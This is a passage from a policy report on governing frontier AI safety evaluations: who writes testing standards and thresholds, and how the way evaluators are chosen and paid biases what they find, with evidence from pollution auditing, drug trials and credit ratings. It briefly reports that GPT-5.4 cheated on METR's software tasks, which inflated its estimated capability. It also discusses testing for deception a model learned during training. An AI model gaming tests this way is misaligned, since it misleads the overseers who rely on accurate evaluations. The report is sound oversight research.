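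The assumption that attempts are independent also matters, because a 10% average could come from a model that always succeeds at one task in ten and always fails at the other nine. Ten attempts at each task wouldn't help this model, so it would pass under either rule. Evaluators can tell the two models apart only if they repeat the attempts and report the results for each task.

Real results also depend on how a test is run and scored. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators cites a test of hacking skills in which AISI let models use 100 million tokens of text instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising when the budget ran out. The playbook also describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared to manage software jobs that take a skilled person about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers threw out the successes that came from cheating, the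 estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR doesn't set a pass mark, but if a guideline had set one at 10 hours, the verdict would have depended on whether anyone checked for cheating.

### Who drafted the guidance on testing

OpenAI wrote and published the playbook in May 2026, and hopes that it will inform national and international standards. Much of the advice is likely to make a developer's models look less safe, rather than more. OpenAI advises evaluators to use the strongest setup that a capable user might plausibly have, and to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops.

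Other parts of the playbook are more convenient for OpenAI. It asks anyone testing the capabilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is reasonable, since many users will also use Codex, but it makes OpenAI's product part of the procedure for testing OpenAI. The playbook also warns that a test with too large a budget can overstate a danger. That is true, but a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about how large is too large. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, and it sets no score that should stop a release.

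In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft public guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Public employees wrote the draft, which reflects their experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations. NIST invited comments until the end of March but didn't plan to publish them. A group of civil rights and civil society organisations released its own submission, the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which welcomed the framework and asked NIST to expand it. Unless the companies that commented also release their submissions, or someone obtains their emails under disclosure law, outsiders won't be able to compare the final text with what the companies wanted.

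The other route is more open. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general standard, and everything people submit about it becomes part of the public record. NIST chose not to prescribe particular methods, because it thought the field was changing too fast.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) responded that September, asking for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models and recommending that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports. One of these reports covers third-party assessments and describes outsiders as supporting a process that the company's staff run. If NIST agreed, it could base its standard for developers on an account of their existing practices.

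The Forum also asked NIST to say more about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This is sensible, since a model that repeats a textbook doesn't make anyone much more dangerous. But the other tools include other companies' models. Once one company has released a model that can help with an attack, the next can say that its own equally dangerous model adds almost nothing. If every company reasons this way, the acceptable level of danger rises with each release without anyone deciding to raise it.

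It isn't yet clear whether the Forum got what it wanted. According to NIST's project page, the testing standard was still only an outline at the end of July 2026, though the companion draft on documentation was further along.

Companies can also apply to join the NIST AI Consortium, which Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists as a source of input, along with emails and listening sessions. The consortium now has a NIST task group for the testing draft. It accepts applications from any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and members must agree to NIST's terms, which include a research agreement with the government. When the draft is ready, NIST will hand it to the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI standards. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

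OpenAI takes part in both the consortium and SC 42. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. So one company can help with the draft, sit on the committee that finishes it, and help write the instructions for applying it. None of this is secret or improper, and other organisations can join. But the work takes years, and a civil rights group with ten employees will struggle to send someone to every meeting.

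An international network of public institutes used the American guidance AI 800-2 as a basis for the joint guidance it completed in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Anything that companies persuaded NIST to include in its January draft may therefore have reached institutes in Kenya and Japan by July. Industry leaders and civil society organisations also joined the network's meeting in Seoul that month.

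*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives useful technical advice, such as adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores from a different set. It warns that the number of attempts affects results. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This is a good way to catch a faulty setup, but an evaluator whose result matches the developer's score may never look for a mistake that both made.

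Think tanks also contribute. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it with support from Google. The authors developed the ratings in workshops with 39 experts, some from frontier developers and some from evaluators. A company could cite a high rating to refuse an evaluator's request, and Google is one of the companies that receive such requests. Its support doesn't show that the ratings are biased, though, and developers know a lot about threats to their own systems. RUSI disclosed the support at the front of the report and named many of the participants, so readers can take Google's involvement into account.

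### How the European code changed between drafts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best example for tracing how a text changed during drafting, because the Commission published several drafts. The EU AI Office ran the process, independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Model developers also had their own workshops with these experts.

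The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. In February 2025, executives at Google and Meta publicly attacked the code. The third draft, in March, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested. The final code, from July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

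The order of events fits the theory that companies got the list shortened, but doesn't prove it. The drafters also heard from many other people, and some experts think other laws deal with discrimination better. The published drafts show that the text changed, but not whose argument persuaded the drafters.

The code may also be temporary. The AI Act lets developers rely on it until there is a formal European standard. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Another committee, JTC 21, is already writing standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the committee's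 members came from companies or consultancies. If the EU uses the same system for general-purpose models, developers could have a larger role in writing the standard than they had in writing the code.

### The missing threshold

None of these texts sets a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Hurel and colleagues deal with access. The European code requires companies to define their own risk levels and criteria for accepting risk. NIST's outline has each organisation set its own objectives, as does a newer NIST framework that offers organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations (described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

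More guidance is coming from both NIST and the British institute, AISI. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it, and "SI" is the administration's new name for AI. The title suggests that the draft gives advice on measuring uplift rather than a limit on how much is acceptable. AISI will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

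The White House's unpublished testing framework may contain a threshold, but only for hacking ability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

Public bodies have a respectable reason for not setting a pass mark. Nobody knows what score on a virology test corresponds to a real chance of an epidemic, and a public body that picked a number too early might have to defend a bad one for years. Developers don't know either, but they set thresholds anyway, so while public bodies wait for better science, the company selling the model decides how much danger is acceptable.

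### Why an independent auditor doesn't make an independent standard

Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which succeeds 10% of the time, has a safety framework that allows one attempt and sets the threshold at 50%. The developer hires auditors who have no ties to it, gives them everything they ask for, and lets them publish whatever they like. They correctly report that staff ran the test properly, that the model scored 10%, and that the company followed its framework when it released the model.

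Now suppose a rival builds an equally capable model, but its framework allows ten attempts. Its auditors, who are just as honest, report that the model crossed the threshold. The first company has the weaker framework, but customers who read only the conclusions would think it has the safer model.

If a company's framework is flawed, an audit of whether the company followed it will be flawed too. This matters now because Illinois's SB 315 has auditors check compliance partly against the developer's own framework. Making the auditors more independent wouldn't help, because the framework's threshold would still be 50% even if they took no money from the company and didn't depend on it for access.

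Such audits are still worth having. They stop companies from breaking their promises, which does sometimes happen. A published framework also lets outsiders compare companies, and a firm might be embarrassed to have the most lenient threshold in the industry. But this works only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare. A promise to act when a model offers "significant" help to an amateur could mean almost anything until someone specifies the test and the number of attempts.

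Auditors could also judge whether the framework itself is good enough, as Brundage and colleagues want. There is no public standard for this, so each audit firm would have to invent its own. A developer could then choose the firm with the most lenient standard.

Financial auditing avoids part of this problem. An American auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that a separate body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes for all companies. A company can't define profit and then hire an auditor to confirm that it followed its own definition. Accounting scandals still happen, but the audited profits of different companies are roughly comparable.

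### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

A developer can also influence a test by paying for it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. The first version of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention that OpenAI had funded the work.

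On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with no more than about 2% for earlier models. The same day, an updated version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark didn't know about the funding until then or later.

People began to complain online in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

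Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but a company can benefit from owning a test without cheating. It can see which kinds of problem its models fail at and work on those areas, while its rivals have to guess. It can also choose when to announce a result, and OpenAI announced one before most readers knew it had paid for the test.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. There are innocent explanations for the gap between this and OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a better setup, the released model was a different version, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Here too, the score depended heavily on how much effort the tester put in.

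Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. In 2025 it added a harder set of problems, also funded by OpenAI, and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI entirely. Epoch can now compare a model's score on the problems OpenAI has seen with its score on the others, and a large gap would be a warning sign. This is a better safeguard than a verbal promise because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

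The stakes were fairly low, since no framework blocks a model's release for being good at mathematics. A similar arrangement would be much more worrying for a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

The American government and the company Scale AI divided the work differently on DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, a set of 600 questions that Scale built with CAISSI, the government's testing centre. The questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a substance. Government officials chose the subject. Scale had the expertise to write the test and kept the questions private, but its head of policy said the government should analyse the results and make policy. Scale tried the test on about 30 models and found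 that they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

The government chose which risk to test and judged the results, while its private partner, Scale, supplied much of the technical skill under a joint research agreement. But in 2025 Meta, which trains its own large models, bought 49% of Scale. Meta's shares carry no votes, and Scale may have strict rules to keep the test questions away from Meta. Still, a government that wants a test developers can't influence should probably ask who owns the company writing it.

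### Applying the Oxford criteria

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, try to decide who should write each test. Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo considers four arrangements: a public institute writes the test alone, writes it with contractors, pays third parties to write it, or leaves it to the AI company. The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between them, but the section that defines them numbers only eight.

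The memo's worked example is a test for detailed help with advanced biological weapons. The table sets out that example, then applies the same criteria to two jobs the memo doesn't discuss: testing whether a model learned to deceive its developer during training, and setting the threshold for either test.

| Criterion | Test for advanced biological weapons | Test for deception learned in training | The threshold |
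|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Weapons specialists, many of them in government | A small number of researchers at developers and evaluators | Specialists can estimate the danger; how much to accept is a political judgement |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | Mostly company secrets | Usually little |
| Urgency | High | High | High, since companies release models without a public one |
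| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in a public body | Weaker in a developer with a launch date | Weaker in a developer with a launch date |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Extensive, including versions from during training | None |
| Cost | High | High | Low |
| Expertise in the method | High | Very high | Low |
| How easily others can check the work | Hard | Hard | Easy, if the author publishes the number and the reasons |
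| Likely author | A public institute, in-house | Outside evaluators working inside the developer | A public body, with advice from developers and evaluators |

The case for leaving tests to developers rests on their skill, their access and the cost of doing the work elsewhere. These reasons matter a great deal for the deception test but hardly at all for the pass mark. So someone could reasonably want a government to set the pass mark even if they think governments are very bad at testing AI.

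The main difficulty is that the criteria conflict. When a danger is close and no good test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues want whoever can write one fastest to do it, and that will often be the developer. But the developer may also have the strongest reason to write a lenient test. Thurnherr and colleagues handle this partly by asking whether a public body could detect a bad test, and how long that would take. If officials could spot a useless test within a week, it matters less who wrote it. This seems right, although it assumes that officials can judge a test they couldn't have written.

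For other dangers, the memo recommends a mixture of approaches. Its example is a study of whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon with public information. The study needs biologists but no secret information and little special access, so public institutes could pay several third parties to do it. The institutes might also require companies to develop their own tests that outsiders can check. Several tests by different authors would be harder for one company to influence.

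The memo's authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute, and a researcher who had worked on evaluations at OpenAI. A plan that sends public money to third-party evaluators would suit some of their employers. The memo lists the affiliations and states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point.

### What developers can contribute, and how to limit their influence

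Developers should help draft the guidelines because they often learn first that a testing method has stopped working. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking tasks when the software around the model condensed its earlier work and kept the important parts. A guideline written without this knowledge could lead evaluators to report that a dangerous model was harmless. The Forum also made good technical points in its comments to NIST, such as that a finished product with safeguards needs different tests from the underlying model.

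The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a broader case for voluntary, industry-led standards, which it thinks can adapt to new technology while keeping companies accountable. Companies are also more likely to follow a standard they helped to write, which matters when nobody can force them to. But a company may be willing to follow a standard because the company removed the parts it disliked. And the argument from expertise mostly concerns how to run a test. A developer's engineers know more than anyone about what its model can do, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should have to accept.

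The simplest protection is to publish what everyone asked for, along with the drafters' reasons for agreeing or refusing. NIST publishes submissions for its zero drafts but didn't plan to for AI 800-2, and it could easily do so for both. This would make large changes much easier to trace, though it wouldn't capture what people say in private meetings.

Drafters and companies could also commit to the details of a test before it begins. The network's guidance describes preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start work on the model. If the preregistered plan includes the threshold and the number of attempts, a company that sees a worrying 52% after seven attempts can't then decide that six were enough. Preregistration doesn't help if the company chose a lenient threshold, so it works best when someone else sets it.

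Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies could accredit the third parties that write tests and negotiate access to models on their behalf, so that a small evaluator doesn't have to bargain alone with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies could be required to report which evaluations they have developed, with a fuller version for officials. In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues also warn governments that if officials spell out exactly which tests they expect, evaluators may stop trying anything else.

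The advantage that money gives companies is harder to fix, because taking part in standards work is expensive and they can afford it more easily than anyone else. Accounting offers one model. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act funded the Financial Accounting Standards Board through a compulsory levy on listed companies, so it no longer depended on voluntary contributions. Companies still lobbied the board. In 1994, before the levy, it dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, after fierce opposition from business and the Senate. Ten years later it tried again, and went ahead even though the House of Representatives voted to block most of the rule. The levy probably wasn't the main reason, since the Enron scandal had changed many people's minds and the Senate never passed the House's bill. But the board didn't have to ask the companies it had angered for the next year's budget,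 and a body that set thresholds for AI would need the same protection.

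## Does choosing and paying the evaluator change what it finds?

A body that writes safety thresholds needs income that companies can't cut off, and so does an evaluator that may have to report that a company's model failed. Today, an evaluator of frontier AI that takes a fee is usually chosen and paid by the developer it evaluates. Brundage and colleagues call this "auditee pays".

Almost everyone agrees that an evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on what it finds. That rule is useful, but it doesn't solve most of the problem.

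### Why a fixed fee can still bias a report

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects the contract to run for another five years, for a total of $5 million. The developer must pay the same fee whatever the report concludes, but the evaluator believes that an adverse report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. An adverse report therefore costs the evaluator 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million, in expectation. The evaluator has this financial incentive even if the developer makes no threats and breaks no rules.

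Brundage and colleagues call the rule against result-based fees insufficient for this reason. But changing who pays can't remove all the pressure, since even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's goodwill for future access.

Payment can bias even an honest evaluator. Testing a model involves many small decisions, such as whether to spend three more days trying to break a safeguard, or whether to call the safeguard weak or merely imperfect. An evaluator with $2 million at stake could make each of these decisions in the client's favor and sincerely believe that every one was reasonable.

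Concern for its reputation should discourage an evaluator from softening its reports, since it may lose other clients if it gets caught. But this works only if clients want a strict evaluator, because a reputation for leniency attracts developers who prefer a lenient one.

### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether choosing and paying an evaluator changes what it finds comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

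The old system's rules included several of the protections that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories in the trial's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors apparently didn't take them.

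The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
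4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit.

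The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new one. This second result is the most useful for anyone designing rules for evaluators, because it shows that the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

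Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings count for less. The share of factories within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters made the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

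### Which part of the new system worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate even at factories under the old system when engineers had recently checked their work there.

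The researchers think the higher fee, the checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor who faced no checks could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Checks would be a weak deterrent without random assignment, because an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients.

The evaluator with the $1 million contract shows why checks alone are weak. Suppose an overseer repeats one evaluation in five and always notices a softened report. Softening the report saves the evaluator an expected $2 million, so the penalty for getting caught would have to be at least $10 million, twice the value of the whole contract, to outweigh that gain. If someone else chose the evaluator for each job, the evaluator would no longer lose the contract over an adverse report, and even a small penalty could keep it honest.

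The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect could fade if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. India's national rules for environmental audits now also use random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). The idea is therefore practical enough for governments to adopt, but this doesn't show that the effect lasted.

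### Sponsored drug studies

Medicine has much more data, but none of it comes from an experiment. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from a network that summarises medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funding. In the pooled results, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

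The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found too little evidence to tell whether sponsored studies also reported fewer harms.

Companies may also sponsor studies mainly of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would make the results look better without anyone distorting them. The reviewers nevertheless attribute the difference to bias. They also found that a study's written conclusions agreed with its results less often if the study was sponsored, which is hard to explain by the choice of products.

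Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias may come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which version of a model to test and how many attempts to allow it.

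### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The 2011 US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 of these securities in 2006 and 2007. By 2010, they had downgraded many of the securities rated AAA, the top rating, to junk. The subcommittee named the conflict of interest in the payment system as one significant cause among many of the inaccurate ratings.

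Since nearly everyone underestimated the risk in the housing market, the collapse alone can't show how much the payments mattered. An earlier change at S&P provides better evidence. In 1974, it stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after the switch. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from leniency, because the issuer was likely to pay high fees or had weak credit.

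Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looked at the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. This may be because companies share more with agencies they hire. AI developers can similarly argue that an evaluator on good terms with a company may see more of how it works.

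Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give stronger evidence that business interests affect ratings. In one, a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than the team that handled business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

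### What carries over to AI

No comparable study of AI evaluators appears to exist. Kalkar and colleagues say research is still needed on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements, and Brundage and colleagues describe the evidence on other ways of paying auditors as limited. So nobody can say whether METR or Apollo Research would have written anything different if someone else had chosen or paid them.

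The incentive carries over well to AI, because a frontier developer can choose its evaluator and drop it the next year, just as a factory in Gujarat could drop its auditor. The trial also suggests that certificates, limits on how long an auditor can stay with a client, and the threat of disqualification achieve little if nobody checks the auditor's work. Anyone planning to rely on accreditation for AI auditing should take that result seriously.

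The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat were selling paperwork at the lowest price, while most frontier AI evaluators are small organisations whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI. They seem unlikely to invent results. If payment biases them, it would more likely affect how hard they look and how they word their conclusions, which is closer to what Cochrane found in medicine. That could change as the business grows and attracts firms that care mainly about the fee.

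An AI evaluator's work is also harder to check. A second engineer could measure the same chimney a week later and get a number that everyone accepted as the truth. A second evaluator could re-run a set of biology questions in much the same way, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour was an attempt to deceive. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would therefore suit only some AI tests.

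Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator willing to shut factories down. Factories cleaned up because accurate reports could cost them money. AI has no public limit on how dangerous a model may be, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour less.

Random assignment also needs adjusting, because learning how a developer's systems work can take weeks and starting again with a new team every year would be wasteful. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than one year. They also think reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few large firms, but point out that in the United States, reports were unreliable without supervision even in very concentrated markets.

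### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but there has been little so far. Under Anthropic's deal with Accenture, the largest new arrangement, the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator.

The table compares the main alternatives with the present system.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who assigns the evaluator | What can go wrong |
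|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | An adverse report can cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator and the developer agree to work together | Money can stop suddenly; donors may hold stakes in AI companies; the developer can still refuse access |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | A company can stop contributing; contributors may influence the fund |
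| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A regulator or separate administrator | It needs legislation; industry or politicians may capture the administrator |
| Insurers | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | It has little at stake in losses beyond its capital |
| Customers | Businesses that use the models | Customers or a body acting for them | Customers may want good news; each can wait for others to pay |
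| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | A developer that expects a bad result can stay out |

A plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would have developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is about what an S&P 500 company pays its financial auditors. Even four companies paying $10 million each would raise $40 million a year, enough for up to 40 audits at AAL-2, the moderate level of assurance, if each audit cost $1 million.

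The fund, rather than the developers, would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly because competition authorities may worry when rivals pool their money. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. Developers could no longer decide whether to rehire an evaluator based on its last report, but the plan calls for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, to help start the fund and provide the first money. The biggest contributor could also leave the fund if the evaluators' findings embarrassed it.

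Meta voluntarily gave some independence to its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, to fund the board for six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and Meta can't end them, which protects members from punishment for any one decision. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so it depends on the company's goodwill in the long run.

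### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory. They point to the fees that US public companies must by law pay towards the PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors. They also cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. The law they propose would require AI developers to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models need. Companies that use AI would contribute later, as verification spreads to them.

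A separate administrator, which neither developers nor evaluators could help govern, would hold the money and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting evaluation plans. A committee would first check whether each plan was technically good enough and then compare prices only among those that passed, because the cheap audits in Gujarat show what can happen when price comes first. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a friendlier one.

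The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. An evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. To be paid, it would have to use qualified staff and follow its approved plan, explaining any changes. This rule is sensible when nobody can measure the right answer, but an evaluator that faithfully carried out a mediocre plan would still be paid in full.

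The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. It would serve roughly the same purpose as the engineers' visits in Gujarat. Without the reserve, the plan would lack one of the parts that Duflo and colleagues thought essential.

Under a levy, developers would still apply pressure by lobbying whoever set the administrator's budget. The drug fees carry a similar risk. Congress has to renew them every few years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand. So a company may have no say over who reviews its own drug, but the industry still has some influence over how reviews work.

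The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees and assign an auditor to each job. Taking the choice of auditor away from developers is probably the proposal's most valuable change. But the fees are opt-in, so a careful developer might join to show that it had nothing to hide, while a careless one kept hiring its own evaluators. Customers or government buyers could put pressure on the careless developer by insisting on an audit assigned by the clearinghouse.

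The proposal also raises the concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. That is one of its reasons for having the government oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself. But an administration that wanted to help or punish a company could also try to influence which auditor that company got. Published rules and random selection from a list of qualified auditors would make this harder.

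A government could start with something simpler than a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. The firm pays, but the regulator can choose the expert. An AI law could work the same way. An evaluator would still take the developer's money, but it would no longer lose its next job from that developer for writing an adverse report, unless the regulator also disliked strict reports.

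### When insurers or customers pay

Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural clients for auditors, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Like compulsory insurance, this arrangement works less well for catastrophes that would cost more than an insurer could pay.

Evaluations paid for by customers may also be biased, even though customers suffer if a product fails. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that when investors pay for credit ratings, the ratings tend to favor the positions those investors already hold. An investor who owns a company's bonds doesn't want them downgraded. Similarly, a bank that has spent two years building its services on one AI model may be reluctant to pay for a report that the model is unsafe.

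The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at spotting a doubtful rating. So it would help to have several kinds of customer pay for an AI evaluation, and to publish enough detail for outsiders to criticise it.

Customers also have a reason to let someone else pay. If one hospital buys an evaluation and the results become public, every other hospital gets them free. Keeping the results secret would solve that problem, but it would also keep them from people who need protection but never bought anything.

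### Revenue caps in a concentrated industry

As long as developers pay evaluators directly, a cap on income from any one client could limit the harm to evaluators' independence. An evaluator can afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides half. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they are unsure what the figure should be for AI.

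Capping the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one client is difficult because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with four of them as clients could get at most 60% of its income from them under a 15% cap, or 40% under a 10% cap, and would have to find the rest elsewhere. To live entirely on fees from frontier developers, it would need at least seven clients under a 15% cap or ten under a 10% cap, and there may not be that many willing to pay for a serious audit.

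The caps also get harder to meet as audits get more thorough. If one developer's audit costs $3 million a year, an evaluator needs a total income of $20 million to stay within a 15% cap and $30 million to stay within a 10% cap. That is a lot for organisations as small as Apollo Research and METR. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20 staff and METR had 21 to 50.

Grants can fill the gap, but losing one can put the evaluator over the cap. Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million, made up of $1.5 million from each of four developers and a $4 million grant. Each developer supplies 15% of its income, which is exactly the cap. If the donor withdraws, the evaluator's income falls to $6 million and each developer supplies 25% of it without paying any more. The evaluator would then have to give up clients when it most needed their money.

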